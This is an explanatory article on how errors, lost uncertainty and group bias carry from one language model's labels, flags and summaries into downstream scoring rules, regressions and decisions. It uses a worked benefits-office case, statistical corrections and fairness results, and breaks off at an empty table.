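# Harms that arise when one AI model's output becomes another system's input

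## How one model's output becomes another system's input

Many organisations use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to read and write it, to condense letters, case notes, essays and applications into a category, a yes-or-no mark, a number or a paragraph. A second model, a scoring formula or an official then uses that result to make a decision about a person. This arrangement is a pipeline, a sequence of models, rules and people in which the output of one is the input of the next. The model that produces the result is the upstream model, the result is the intermediate output, and the model, rule or official that uses it is the downstream system. Harm can arise at the hand-over even when each part passes its own tests, because the downstream system acts on the intermediate output and may never receive the original text.

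### A letter to a benefits office

In an invented but ordinary case, a man on disability benefits misses an appointment, and the benefits office warns that it may suspend his payments. He writes back: "I was in hospital overnight after a fall. I have told you this twice and nobody answers. I can't keep doing this."

The office gets more post than its staff can read on the day it arrives, so a language model reads it first. The model chooses a tone label from a short list, which helps staff pick a suitable style of reply. For this letter, it estimates a 48% chance of "angry", 44% of "distressed" and 8% of "neutral", and it passes on "angry". It also estimates a 41% chance that the writer needs urgent help. A risk flag is a yes-or-no mark that a person or case may need attention. The office wants one only when the chance is 50% or above, so the model doesn't flag the letter. Finally, the model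 writes in its summary that the claimant missed the appointment, gives a hospital stay as the reason, complains of unanswered letters and attaches no evidence.

A scoring rule takes the label, the flag and one item from the case record. It gives 60 points for a risk flag, 30 for the label "distressed" and 20 for a health condition on file. Anyone with 50 points or more gets a phone call the same day. This man has 20 points, so his case joins the ordinary queue. Some days later an official reads the summary, finds no proof of the hospital stay and suspends the payment.

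The label was defensible, the summary was accurate, the rule added up its points correctly and the official followed procedure. But if the model had output the label that came a close second, the score would have been 50 and somebody would have phoned. Nobody saw the man's last sentence, which might well have made a human reader stop.

### Why organisations build such pipelines

There are good reasons to feed one model's output into another system, and the first is volume. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives about 25,000 items of post a day that fit none of its standard forms. *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader* (Booth, 2025) described the difficulty of deciding which to answer first when some come from the country's most vulnerable people. The public record for DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, from November 2025, covers two tools that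 process this post after it is scanned. One searches for signs of problems such as suicide risk or financial hardship and produces a daily list for trained staff. The other assigns each remaining letter one of nine themes, such as a change of address, so that it reaches the right team.

Speed also matters. People on Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can send messages through an online journal. Staff used to mark the urgent ones by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The Department for Work and Pensions now automatically checks about 2 million messages a month and flags those that seem urgent, according to the record for *Urgent Journal Messages* (October 2025). Faster flagging helps someone in danger even if many of the flags are false alarms.

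Cost is another reason to reuse models. DWP built its letter tools on BART, an existing model from Facebook AI that can sort text into categories for which it has had no training examples, so the department could write its own list of themes and begin. Its development tests used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, and staff checked the outputs by hand each day after launch. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) see this kind of reuse as a sign of a maturing industry, since it lowers costs and lets each firm specialise. There are also engineering reasons to build a system from separate models. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out that different teams or cloud providers often own the parts, and that some parts need retraining every few hours while others are too large for that. The drawback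 is that the system then depends on an upstream model that its owner may change.

### What a hand-over removes

Uncertainty is usually the first information lost when one system passes its output to another. A 48-to-44 near tie became "angry", and a 41% chance of urgent need became no flag. The journal tool works similarly, though with a simpler model. As DWP describes it, the software searches a message for certain words and phrases, multiplies them by weights to get a probability, and compares the result with a threshold, the score at which a downstream system changes its decision. Messages above the threshold look the same on the case manager's screen, where they appear in red, whether they passed it narrowly or by a wide margin.

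Context is also lost. The model in the benefits office was given one letter but not the two before it, so it could not check the complaint about unanswered post. Sometimes context is left out deliberately. DWP accepts that using only the text of a message may lead to some inaccurate predictions, and says it does this so that the tool processes less sensitive information. Privacy and accuracy conflict here, and an office could reasonably prioritise either.

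The original wording may be the most serious loss, because a later reader would need it to notice a mistake. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured how rewording hides errors in a chain of four language-model stages that turned company filings into a financial report. The first stage extracted figures, the second calculated changes, the third wrote the prose and the fourth reviewed it. Each stage received only the previous stage's text, with no sources or confidence scores. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures after the first stage, then asked another model, GPT-4o, to look for suspicious claims in the text at each point. It caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the first stage's text and 50.9% in the last stage's. Most of the drop occurred as raw figures became calculations and then narrative. The reviewing stage, which changed little, accounted for 2.3 percentage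 points.

Part of that fall may have occurred because some planted errors dropped out before the final report, where no judge could spot them. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% survived to that stage. The rates also come from figures in company accounts, which have a correct value, unlike a sentence such as "I can't keep doing this." If the summary left that sentence out, it is hard to see how anyone could tell without going back to the letter.

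Finally, an output gets separated from its original purpose. The office wanted tone labels for choosing a style of reply, but the scoring rule treats them as evidence of need. In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this "role mismatch", where a quantity meant for diagnosis or ranking is later used as a gate and nobody has asked whether it can support the stronger use. This happens easily because outputs sit in files and databases where other teams find them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper on software maintenance, calls systems that silently take in a model's output "undeclared consumers". DWP states publicly that its letter tools do not influence decisions about entitlement, but a theme label copied into another database would not include that limit.

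### Labels, flags, scores and summaries

The form of the intermediate output determines how much information from the original text reaches the next system. A label assigns a text to one category from a fixed list, so if the writer is both angry and frightened, an emotion label can record only one of the two. A risk flag holds even less detail because it has only two possible values. When a downstream model uses a label to make a prediction, the label becomes a feature, meaning an input variable.

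A numerical score preserves differences of degree that a yes-or-no flag loses. If the scoring rule had received 0.41 instead of a missing flag, it could have given partial points. But the score needs an explanation of what it measures. A score of 0.41 might be an estimated chance of urgent need, the model's confidence in its own answer, or a position in a ranking where only the order matters. A downstream system that confuses these will produce wrong results that look precise.

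Of the four forms, only a summary can keep reasons and circumstances, but it doesn't mark where something is missing. It is also the hardest to grade, because it can leave out the fact that mattered even when every sentence in it is true.

Who or what receives an output matters as much as the output's form. Software takes the value as given. The scoring rule awards 30 points to every letter labelled "distressed", whether the model was nearly certain or nearly undecided. This consistency is useful because anyone with the inputs can rerun the rule and get the same answer. A person can hesitate, read the original letter or make a phone call. DWP's daily list includes a reference to the scanned letter so that staff can read it before deciding whether to step in. Whether they read it will depend on how much time they have and whether anything they see gives them cause for doubt.

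The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to record such outputs as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts", together with where they came from. This advice is relevant to both receivers. It appears in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), which is under review after a change in the law. Xia and colleagues argue that human oversight cannot restore a sign of uncertainty once software has lost it. That seems slightly too strong for the benefits office, where an official who has the letter could start again from the beginning, but it is right for an official who has only the summary.

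### The pipeline as a directed graph

Wu and colleagues represent a machine-learning system as a directed acyclic graph. Each point is a model, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first model's output is an input to the second. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Hopkins and colleagues give a hiring example in which the steps form a single line. A tool that recognises text in images feeds a text extractor, which feeds a prediction of the candidate's quality, which feeds the hiring tool.

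A diagram of the benefits office needs points for documents, rules and people as well as models. An arrow runs from the letter to the language model, but none runs from the letter to the official. One arrow from the model carries the label and the flag to the scoring rule, and another carries the summary to the official. An arrow also runs from the case record to the scoring rule, and one runs from the rule to the official because the rule sets the case's place in the queue.

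The same picture fits on one line. Write *x* for the letter and *r* for the case record, *T*, *F* and *S* for the steps that produce the tone label, the flag and the summary, *R* for the scoring rule and *D* for the official's judgement. Then:

decision = *D*( *S*(*x*), *R*( *T*(*x*), *F*(*x*), *r* ) )

This nesting is composition, the joining of separate components into one system. The letter *x* appears only inside *T*, *F* and *S*, so *D* depends entirely on what those steps let through, however careful the official is. The formula also shows that the model's reading reaches the official twice. A low place in the queue and a calm summary look like two pieces of evidence that agree, but both come from the same reading of the letter, which the official may not know. Hopkins and colleagues observe that people who run one component usually know what feeds it directly, but know much less about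 the connections further upstream.

Some arrangements do contain a loop. In another example from Hopkins and colleagues, a company uses a language model to write articles, and the model's developer later collects them from the web to train the next version. The output then serves as training data, which alters the model itself and so affects the treatment of everyone who comes later. In the benefits office, the output is run-time input, which changes the decision about one man but leaves the model as it was. The two can exist side by side. The journal tool's flag moves a message up today's list, while DWP staff can also add their own flags for the department to use when it retrains the model. The harms at issue in a pipeline are those of run-time input, since training on model output is a separate subject with different remedies.

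### Counting the errors

The damage a flag does depends on how often it is wrong, in which direction and for whom. Suppose the office draws 100 letters at random and experienced staff judge which writers needed urgent help. Half the letters come from people writing in their first language and half from people writing in a second.

| Writers | In need, flagged | In need, missed | Not in need, flagged | Not in need, not flagged | Total |
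|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 9 | 1 | 2 | 38 | 50 |
| Second language | 7 | 3 | 6 | 34 | 50 |
| All | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait whom the system wrongly marks as having it. Here the model flagged 8 of the 80 writers who were not in need, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system fails to mark. The model missed 4 of the 20 writers in need, or 20%. Both calculations follow the standard formulas in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. Overall accuracy is 88%, but a model that never flagged anyone would still be right about 80 of the 100 letters. For this reason, the ICO warns against relying on overall accuracy.

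Lowering the threshold would miss fewer urgent cases but prompt more needless calls. At 40%, the office would have flagged the man who had fallen, along with more people who had no urgent need. A needless call takes a few minutes of an official's time, while a missed one may leave somebody without income, so there is a case for the lower threshold as long as staff still take flags seriously.

Most of a tool's flags can be wrong even when its false positive rate is low. DWP reports that in 2024 its journal tool caught 79.7% of urgent messages, missing about 20%, and that only 15.3% of its flags were correct. If one message in a hundred is urgent, roughly the mix in the department's development data, those figures imply a false positive rate of only about 4.5%. Nearly all messages are harmless, so even a small share of them outnumbers the urgent ones. The true miss rate may be higher than 20%,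 because the staff who supplied the original flags looked only at messages containing particular key words, and an urgent message without them could count as not urgent in the data.

The table also shows that the model misses 10% of people in need who write in their first language and 30% of those who write in a second language. The false positive rates are 5% and 15%, respectively. This is differential error, meaning error whose rate depends on the group, the outcome or another variable in the decision. High overall accuracy can hide it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) examined Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate against human annotators, but it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic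 identity.

Epidemiologists often use the term "differential error" more narrowly. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* defines it as error that depends on the outcome, as when illness affects what patients recall about their past. A benefits office could face the same problem if people close to a crisis write short, broken letters, the kind the model reads least accurately. Most of the people the model missed would then be those least able to wait.

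## How labelling errors carry into the next model

The benefits office might later want to know whether distressed claimants lose their payments more often than others. Its only record of who was distressed is the language model's labels, so an analyst runs a regression using those labels in place of the true state. A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed, and each estimate is called a coefficient. The coefficient may go into a report to managers or set the number of points that a scoring rule gives for a label. Its value depends on which claimants were mislabelled as well as how many.

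### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Let *X* be 1 for a distressed writer and 0 for anyone else, let *L* be the model's label for the same thing, and let *Y* be 1 if the office suspends the payment. The true effect, β, is the difference in suspension rates between distressed writers and the rest:

β = P(*Y*=1 | *X*=1) − P(*Y*=1 | *X*=0)

The vertical bar means "given". "Effect" here means only a difference, whether or not distress causes it.

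Now assume that the model's errors are unrelated to the outcome. Distressed writers whom the model missed lose their payments as often as those it caught, and the same holds among writers who were not distressed. The letters labelled "distressed" are then a mixture. A share P(*X*=1 | *L*=1) of them come from distressed people and the rest do not, so their suspension rate is:

P(*Y*=1 | *L*=1) = P(*Y*=1 | *X*=0) + β × P(*X*=1 | *L*=1)

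The same equation holds for letters without the label, with *L*=0 in place of *L*=1. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect that the analyst will find:

estimated effect = β × [ P(*X*=1 | *L*=1) − P(*X*=1 | *L*=0) ]

The bracketed term equals 1 only if the label is always right. If the label is sometimes wrong but still better than chance, the estimate shrinks towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation.

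Suppose 200 of 1,000 writers are distressed. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity correctly labels 180 of them as distressed and wrongly labels 80 of the other 800. Of the 260 writers with the label, 69.2% are distressed, compared with 2.7% of the 740 without it. An analyst who compares these two groups finds the true gap multiplied by 0.692 − 0.027, or about 0.67. If the office suspends 30% of distressed writers and 10% of the others, the true gap is 20 percentage points, but the analyst finds 13.3, about a third less.

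The measured gap shrinks more when the trait is rare. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 5%, the factor falls to 0.32 because most positive labels are false. The calculation changes if the label is the outcome, as when an analyst asks whether people with a health condition are more often distressed. If the error rates are the same for people with and without the condition, the true gap is multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.8 in this example whatever the prevalence.

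If a downstream model is built only for prediction and learns from the same kind of labels it will later receive, the smaller coefficient is appropriate because it reflects how much evidence a noisy label provides. The noise still weakens the model's predictions. But if staff derive the weights from human judgements and then feed in machine labels, each label counts for too much. In the example, those weights would predict a 30% suspension rate for everyone labelled "distressed", when the actual rate is 23.8%. Noise in one feature also distorts the weights on others. If distress is more common among people with a health condition on file, part of the effect of distress that the label fails to capture will appear to come from the health condition.

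### Errors that depend on other variables

In practice, labelling errors are often differential, meaning they vary with the outcome or another variable in the analysis. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists some ways this happens. A model may consistently give higher scores than people would, misread certain topics, or do worse with particular writing styles or demographic groups.

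In the office's sample of 100 letters, the two language groups had equal need, but the model flagged 11 first-language writers and 13 second-language writers. Anyone who counted flags would find a difference in need that did not exist. The model's errors can also reverse a real difference. Suppose that 20% of first-language writers and 24% of second-language writers were in need, and that the model raised no false alarms but kept its miss rates of 10% and 30%. It would flag 18% of first-language writers and 16.8% of second-language writers, so the group with greater need would appear to have less.

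In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared random and differential error in a simulation. They generated 10,000 patients, about half of whom received a new antibiotic, and set the drug's true effect on an adverse reaction at 1.0 on their regression's scale. Three artificial labellers recorded which patients had the reaction.

| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
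| Changes any label at random, with 15% probability | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old one | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old one | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller produced the smallest bias. The two more accurate labellers differed in accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) also argues that labels from a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a regression if the errors are correlated with a variable under study.

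Language models seem to favour certain labels, and which ones they favour varies between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a lenient model that would make an online community look safer than it is, and a model favouring neutral labels that would make public opinion look less polarised. A researcher who switched models halfway through a project could reverse the conclusion without changing the analysis.

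### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. The texts included tweets, party manifestos and survey answers, and all had reference labels, mostly from people. Eighteen language models labelled the texts using several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then drew up 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

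The researchers tested each hypothesis with the reference labels and again with the models' labels. They counted a model's result as wrong if it showed a statistically significant difference where the reference labels showed none, no significant difference where the reference labels showed one, or a significant difference in the opposite direction. GPT-4o, the best performer, gave wrong results for about 31% of hypotheses. This is the average of its error rates where the reference labels showed no difference (26%) and where they showed one (36%, made up of 32% missed and 4% reversed).

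The larger Qwen2.5 models and the largest Llama 3.1 model came within one percentage point of GPT-4o. The other models tested were GPT-4o-mini, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and smaller Llama and Qwen models. The smallest, with about a billion parameters, led to wrong conclusions half the time, hardly better than random labels. These models date from 2024 or 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so 31% is not an estimate for the models of late 2026.

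Good labelling gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues ran a further regression to find out what predicted a wrong conclusion, and it explained only 15% of the variance. Of that explained variance, 57% was due to whether the analysis had found a significant difference, 21% to the choice of task, and about 8% to labelling performance, measured by the F1 score (which reflects both missed cases and false alarms). Labelling performance therefore accounted for about 1% of the total variance. It still matters, since the risk of a wrong conclusion typically exceeded 40% when F1 fell below 0.5. But on one task, half the hypotheses led to wrong conclusions even with an F1 of 0.93.

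This scoring is strict, because a result that moves from just inside the conventional 5% significance level to just outside it counts as wrong, and errors were most frequent near that line. Simple attenuation could also explain many of the missed differences, but it cannot explain all the errors. For several models and tasks, the labels led to more wrong conclusions than random errors would have at the same F1 score, which suggests differential error. The researchers had also removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, so their reference labels were probably cleaner than those most offices could obtain.

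### Disagreement between models

Two models with similar accuracy can make different errors, though an organisation may treat them as interchangeable. Yang and Wang compared models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Among models that answered more than 60% correctly, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Such differences would have little effect on a ranking by accuracy, but they can greatly change the results of a regression that uses the models' labels.

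One study tested how much model labels can change a finding by repeating two published analyses with eight models in place of the original human labellers. One analysis was of a literacy programme trial among 5,494 young pupils in the United States, where essay scores from trained raters gave an effect of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also showed a benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Choosing the model whose scores correlated best with the raters' would not have given the estimate closest to theirs, because that model's scores produced a rather modest effect.

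In the other analysis, the original researchers had found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials alongside good economic news than bad. Some models reproduced this result, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave the opposite one. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, also found coefficients that changed sign with the choice of measurement. They add that running one model repeatedly does not show whether its answers are correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

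Part of this disagreement may come from the texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three human coders, all given the same instructions, on tasks from 14 political science studies. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much newer than those in the 2025 work. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the human coders averaged 0.61 with each other on the clearer half of the tasks. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. The models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts where the human coders disagreed as on texts where they agreed.

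When Nakamura and colleagues clarified one vague set of rules, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models improved too. The coders had received no training or practice, so a professional team would have set a higher standard. Still, it is hard to define a model's "error" when careful readers cannot agree whether a letter is distressed or merely angry, because the letter may have no true label.

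For such cases, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 200 of 1,000 letters are clearly distressed and another 100 could reasonably go either way, the share of distressed letters lies between 20% and 30%. This range reflects the ambiguity but may be too wide to be useful. It also does not address differential error, because a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make most of its mistakes on one group's letters. The problem affects scores as well as categories. When two sentiment tools scored summaries of care records (discussed in a later section), the correlation between their scores was close to zero.

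### Correcting an estimate with human labels

The usual remedy starts with a validation sample, a random set of cases that people label. An analyst could simply run the regression on that sample and ignore the model. This gives a trustworthy answer but an imprecise one, because it discards every letter that nobody read. Prediction-powered inference keeps the unread letters and uses the sample to estimate how far the model's labels have shifted the answer. For a simple average, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the formula:

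corrected average = average model label, all texts + average of (human label − model label), validation sample

Suppose the model labels 26% of 10,000 letters as distressed, and staff then read 500 of the letters, chosen at random. The model labelled 27% of those 500 as distressed, while staff labelled 21%, so the model's figure for the sample is 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 26% gives a corrected estimate of 20% for the full set. This is lower than the staff's 21% because the model's figure was higher for the sample than for the full set, which suggests that the sample included slightly more distressed writers.

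*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to regression coefficients. The analyst first estimates the coefficient from the model's predictions, then uses the human-labelled data to calculate the "rectifier", a measure of how far prediction errors bias that estimate, and its margin of uncertainty. Applying the whole range of plausible rectifiers to the first estimate gives a confidence interval, a range designed to contain the true value a stated share of the time, such as 95%. The method requires no assumptions about how the model makes its mistakes.

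Design-based supervised learning is a close relative. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe its steps. The analyst decides in advance how likely each text is to go to a human reader, and may give some kinds of text a higher chance. The human-labelled texts then train a second predictor, which estimates the human label from the model's label and the other variables. A text's own human label never contributes to its own prediction. Where the label is the outcome of the regression, each text then receives a corrected value:

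corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of human reading

Texts that nobody read keep their predicted values. The regression then uses this corrected set of values in place of the labels. If the label is an explanatory variable, the same adjustment applies to the equation that the regression solves.

The method works because the regression depends on averages, even though individual corrected values can look absurd. For example, a letter might have a prediction of 0.7 and a 5% chance of human reading. If someone reads it and judges it distressed, its value becomes 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 0.05, or 6.7. If nobody reads it, the value stays at 0.7. Over many repetitions, 95% of the draws would give 0.7 and 5% would give 6.7, which average exactly 1, the correct label.

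### What the corrections cost

Correcting for labelling errors requires paying human readers and makes estimates less precise. Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning, and a similar method that sends people the texts a model is most likely to have mislabelled, greatly reduced false discoveries. However, these methods missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than mixing human and model labels did. Human labels alone often did as well or better. With 100 human labels, false discoveries stayed at around 10%, and with 1,000, the overall rate of wrong conclusions fell to about 20%.

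An analyst can recover some precision by keeping the model's probabilities. The model labelled the fallen man's letter "angry", for instance, but rated "distressed" almost as likely. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give every category a probability, using three sets of texts about media bias, hate speech and protests. They then compared regressions using these probabilities with regressions using only the most likely category.

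Using the probabilities gave smaller errors in only five of nine comparisons without human labels, but in all nine with them. With human labels, the average error in the coefficients fell by 3% to 21% under a prediction-powered correction and by 0.6% to 4% under design-based supervised learning. At the smaller budgets tested, this was equivalent to needing roughly 6% to 12% fewer human labels for the media and protest texts, with less benefit for hate speech. The saving is modest, but storing the probabilities takes very few resources.

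Their results are also more favourable to correction than the 2025 study's. With the same number of human labels, design-based supervised learning with probabilities had a smaller average error than human labels alone in all nine comparisons. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and one counted significant results while the other measured the size of errors.

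On the protest texts, all three models' uncorrected labels were closer to the truth than the corrected estimates based on 450 human labels. On the media texts, Qwen3-32B's uncorrected probabilities were much further off than its corrected ones. An office without a validation sample could not tell which of these situations it was in.

### Using several imperfect labels

Some organisations cannot obtain reliable human labels. Egami and Shin offer a method for this case that uses at least three imperfect labellers, which could be different language models. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent values. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the prevalence of the trait and each labeller's true positive and false positive rates. Two labellers would give only three values for five unknowns.

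Once the analyst has estimated these rates, each label goes through a conversion:

*M* = (label − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a labeller marks "yes" on 90% of texts that have the trait and 10% of texts that lack it, the method converts each "yes" to 1.125 and each "no" to −0.125. The converted labels then average 1 across texts that have the trait and 0 across texts that lack it. The method combines the three converted labels as *M*₁*M*₂ + *M*₁*M*₃ + *M*₂*M*₃ − 2*M*₁*M*₂*M*₃. In this formula, small errors in the estimated rates largely cancel out. The regression uses the result in place of the true label.

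The method assumes that labellers' errors are independent among texts with the same true label and the same measured features. These features can include length, language and difficulty, so the method can account for texts that are hard for every model if the analyst has recorded what makes them hard. It fails if the models tend to make the same mistakes for reasons the features don't capture, which is a serious concern when they have learned from similar data. A fourth labeller allows the analyst to test some consequences of the assumption, but passing the test does not prove the assumption.

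Egami and Shin tested the method on 1,412 online complaints in China, where expert labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. Three language models, used one at a time, gave coefficients from −1.87 to −0.39. Combining them gave −0.84 without any human labels, while design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave −1.28. Over repeated resamples, the nominal 95% intervals contained the expert coefficient 15% to 57% of the time for the single models, 86% for the combined method and 98% for design-based supervised learning. Combining three imperfect labellers gave much better coverage than using one, though the shortfall from 95% suggests their errors were not fully independent.

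### From statistical estimates to individual decisions

These studies concern statistical inference, meaning conclusions about averages and differences across many texts. The 31% figure is a share of hypotheses, so it does not mean that a pipeline using GPT-4o would decide 31% of people's cases wrongly. The corrections also apply to aggregate estimates and do not fix individual labels. An office could estimate the share of distressed claimants perfectly and still label the man who had fallen "angry". A corrected value of 6.7 is useful in a regression but meaningless as a judgement about one person. In the worked example, 80 of the 260 writers labelled "distressed" were not distressed, and adjusting the coefficient does not identify them.

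The reasoning about where errors fall does carry over. If a scoring rule takes its weights from a regression on model labels, any bias in a coefficient becomes a bias in points, which the rule applies to every case. Differential error matters even more directly. If the labels miss distress more often in second-language letters, fewer of those writers will receive a phone call, whatever the labels' overall accuracy. When two equally accurate models disagree, replacing one with the other could also change which people receive a call, even if the total number of calls stayed the same.

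A validation sample remains useful for measuring these error rates, and staff can use stored probabilities to see that a label was a near tie. But Camuffo and colleagues advise researchers against using model labels for high-stakes assessments of individuals, such as hiring, performance evaluation or clinical diagnosis, except as an advisory signal under strict human oversight. They argue that such decisions need a person who is accountable for them, which better statistics would not provide.

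## How fair components can make an unfair system

A downstream system can treat groups unequally when the labels it receives are wrong more often for one group. It can also do so when error rates are equal, because it combines each label or flag with other information that may differ between groups. Researchers have therefore asked when a system made of fair parts is itself fair, and the answer depends partly on how fairness is defined.

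### Individual and group fairness

Individual fairness requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, let *p*(*u*) and *p*(*v*) be the chances that two people, *u* and *v*, receive a "yes". Let *D*(*u*, *v*) measure how much they differ in ways relevant to the decision, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the greatest possible difference. A decision procedure is individually fair if, for every pair of people:

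|*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*)

If two letters to the benefits office differ by 0.1 in urgency, their writers' chances of a phone call may differ by at most 10 percentage points. To use the definition, somebody has to choose *D*, the measure of how alike any two people are. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) calls this the main practical barrier, and its proofs assume that *D* already exists.

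Group fairness compares averages between groups. One version, equal opportunity, requires that people who qualify for a positive outcome receive it at the same rate in every group. The benefits office's model failed this test because it flagged 90% of first-language writers in need but only 70% of second-language writers in need. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, meaning that people who do not qualify receive the positive outcome at the same rate in every group. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates regardless of who qualifies.

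Group fairness is appealing largely because an organisation can check it without a measure of similarity between individuals. But an average can hide a badly treated subgroup. For example, a system might treat women and men equally on average and still disadvantage mothers.

### Two tasks competing for one person

Dwork and Ilvento's first theorem concerns tasks that compete for the same people. Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose a seller of household goods bids to reach Ana with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.2, because Ana is much more likely to buy. An employer bids for each with probability 0.5, because they are equally qualified for the job. Both advertisers can satisfy individual fairness if Ana and Ben differ by at least 0.6 as potential shoppers.

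If both advertisers bid, the seller always offers more and wins. Ana and Ben therefore see the job advertisement only when the employer bids and the seller does not:

Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.10

Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.40

The two do not differ as job candidates, so individual fairness requires that they have the same chance of seeing the job advertisement. Ana's chance is 30 percentage points lower because of her shopping habits, even though the employer treated them identically.

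The simplest case of the proof repeats this calculation with letters in place of numbers. If the preferred task selects two people with different probabilities, and the other task selects both with the same probability *p*′, the gap in the other task is *p*′ times the difference between the first two probabilities. The full theorem covers any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, meaning that at least one pair of people is neither identical nor as different as possible. For any such tasks, some individually fair classifiers (programs that sort people into categories) become unfair when they compete, whatever rule settles ties. Tossing a coin when both advertisers bid, for example, would only halve the gap, giving Ana a 0.30 chance of seeing the job advertisement and Ben 0.45.

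Dwork and Ilvento also simulated the problem with 100 imaginary students, whom a university could invite to either a seminar or a free pizza lunch held at the same time. They built an individually fair classifier for each event, then combined the two under several tie-breaking rules. When the seminar always took priority, 23% of pairs of students differed in their chances of a pizza invitation by more than individual fairness allows. Where violations occurred, they affected 14% to 42% of pairs, depending on the rule and the event. These figures depend on invented students and classifiers, but the violations did not require carefully chosen cases.

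Group tests can miss the same kind of harm. If the seller bids most heavily for new mothers, the employer may notice that its advertisement reaches too few women and bid more for all women. The extra bids succeed mainly with women who are not mothers. The advertisement can then reach women and men at equal rates while mothers still don't see the job, and the employer may have no data on who is a parent.

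### Combining outputs with AND and OR

In a benefits pipeline, the components usually contribute to one decision instead of competing. Dwork and Ilvento call this functional composition, in which a system combines several outputs with logical operations such as AND and OR. The benefits office's scoring rule does this by prompting a phone call to anyone who has a risk flag OR has both the label "distressed" AND a health condition on file.

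Such operations can widen a permitted gap. Take two students whose chances of admission to a college are 0.50 and 0.01, a difference of 0.49 that matches their difference in ability. If both apply to two such colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap grows to 0.73. For two independent classifiers that give the same chances, the general results are:

gap under OR = original gap × (2 − *p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*))

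gap under AND = original gap × (*p*(*u*) + *p*(*v*))

OR therefore widens the gap when the two chances add up to less than 1, and AND widens it when they add up to more than 1. With many applications, both students become almost certain to get at least one offer, so the gap under OR shrinks toward zero. But for initial chances of 0.1 and 0.5, the gap stays above its original size with two to eight applications, a realistic number for a college applicant.

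Combining different tasks is also difficult because each may use a different idea of who is alike. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a university admits ten equally able students, and its aid office gives each the same chance of full funding. Two students can attend without aid because they have family money or a scholarship, but the other eight need it. Admissions and aid both treat the ten equally, yet the students' chances of attending differ with wealth.

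Individual fairness carries over when the downstream system uses only the upstream system's output. For example, if a classifier fairly labels programmers as high, medium or low skill, and interview invitations depend only on that label, then similar programmers have similar chances of an invitation. The guarantee fails when the downstream system adds other information, as most scoring rules do.

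### Equal flag errors and a shared threshold

Suppose, for example, that an agency investigates anyone whose risk score reaches a threshold, and that a language model's flag adds points to that score. Two groups each contain 1,000 people, none of whom the agency should investigate. The model wrongly flags 5% of each group, so the flag passes a test of equal false positive rates.

Everyone in this example would stay below the threshold without a flag, but some are close to it because of their other scores. A flag would push 10% of Group A over the threshold and 30% of Group B. If flag errors are independent of the other scores, the results are:

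| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
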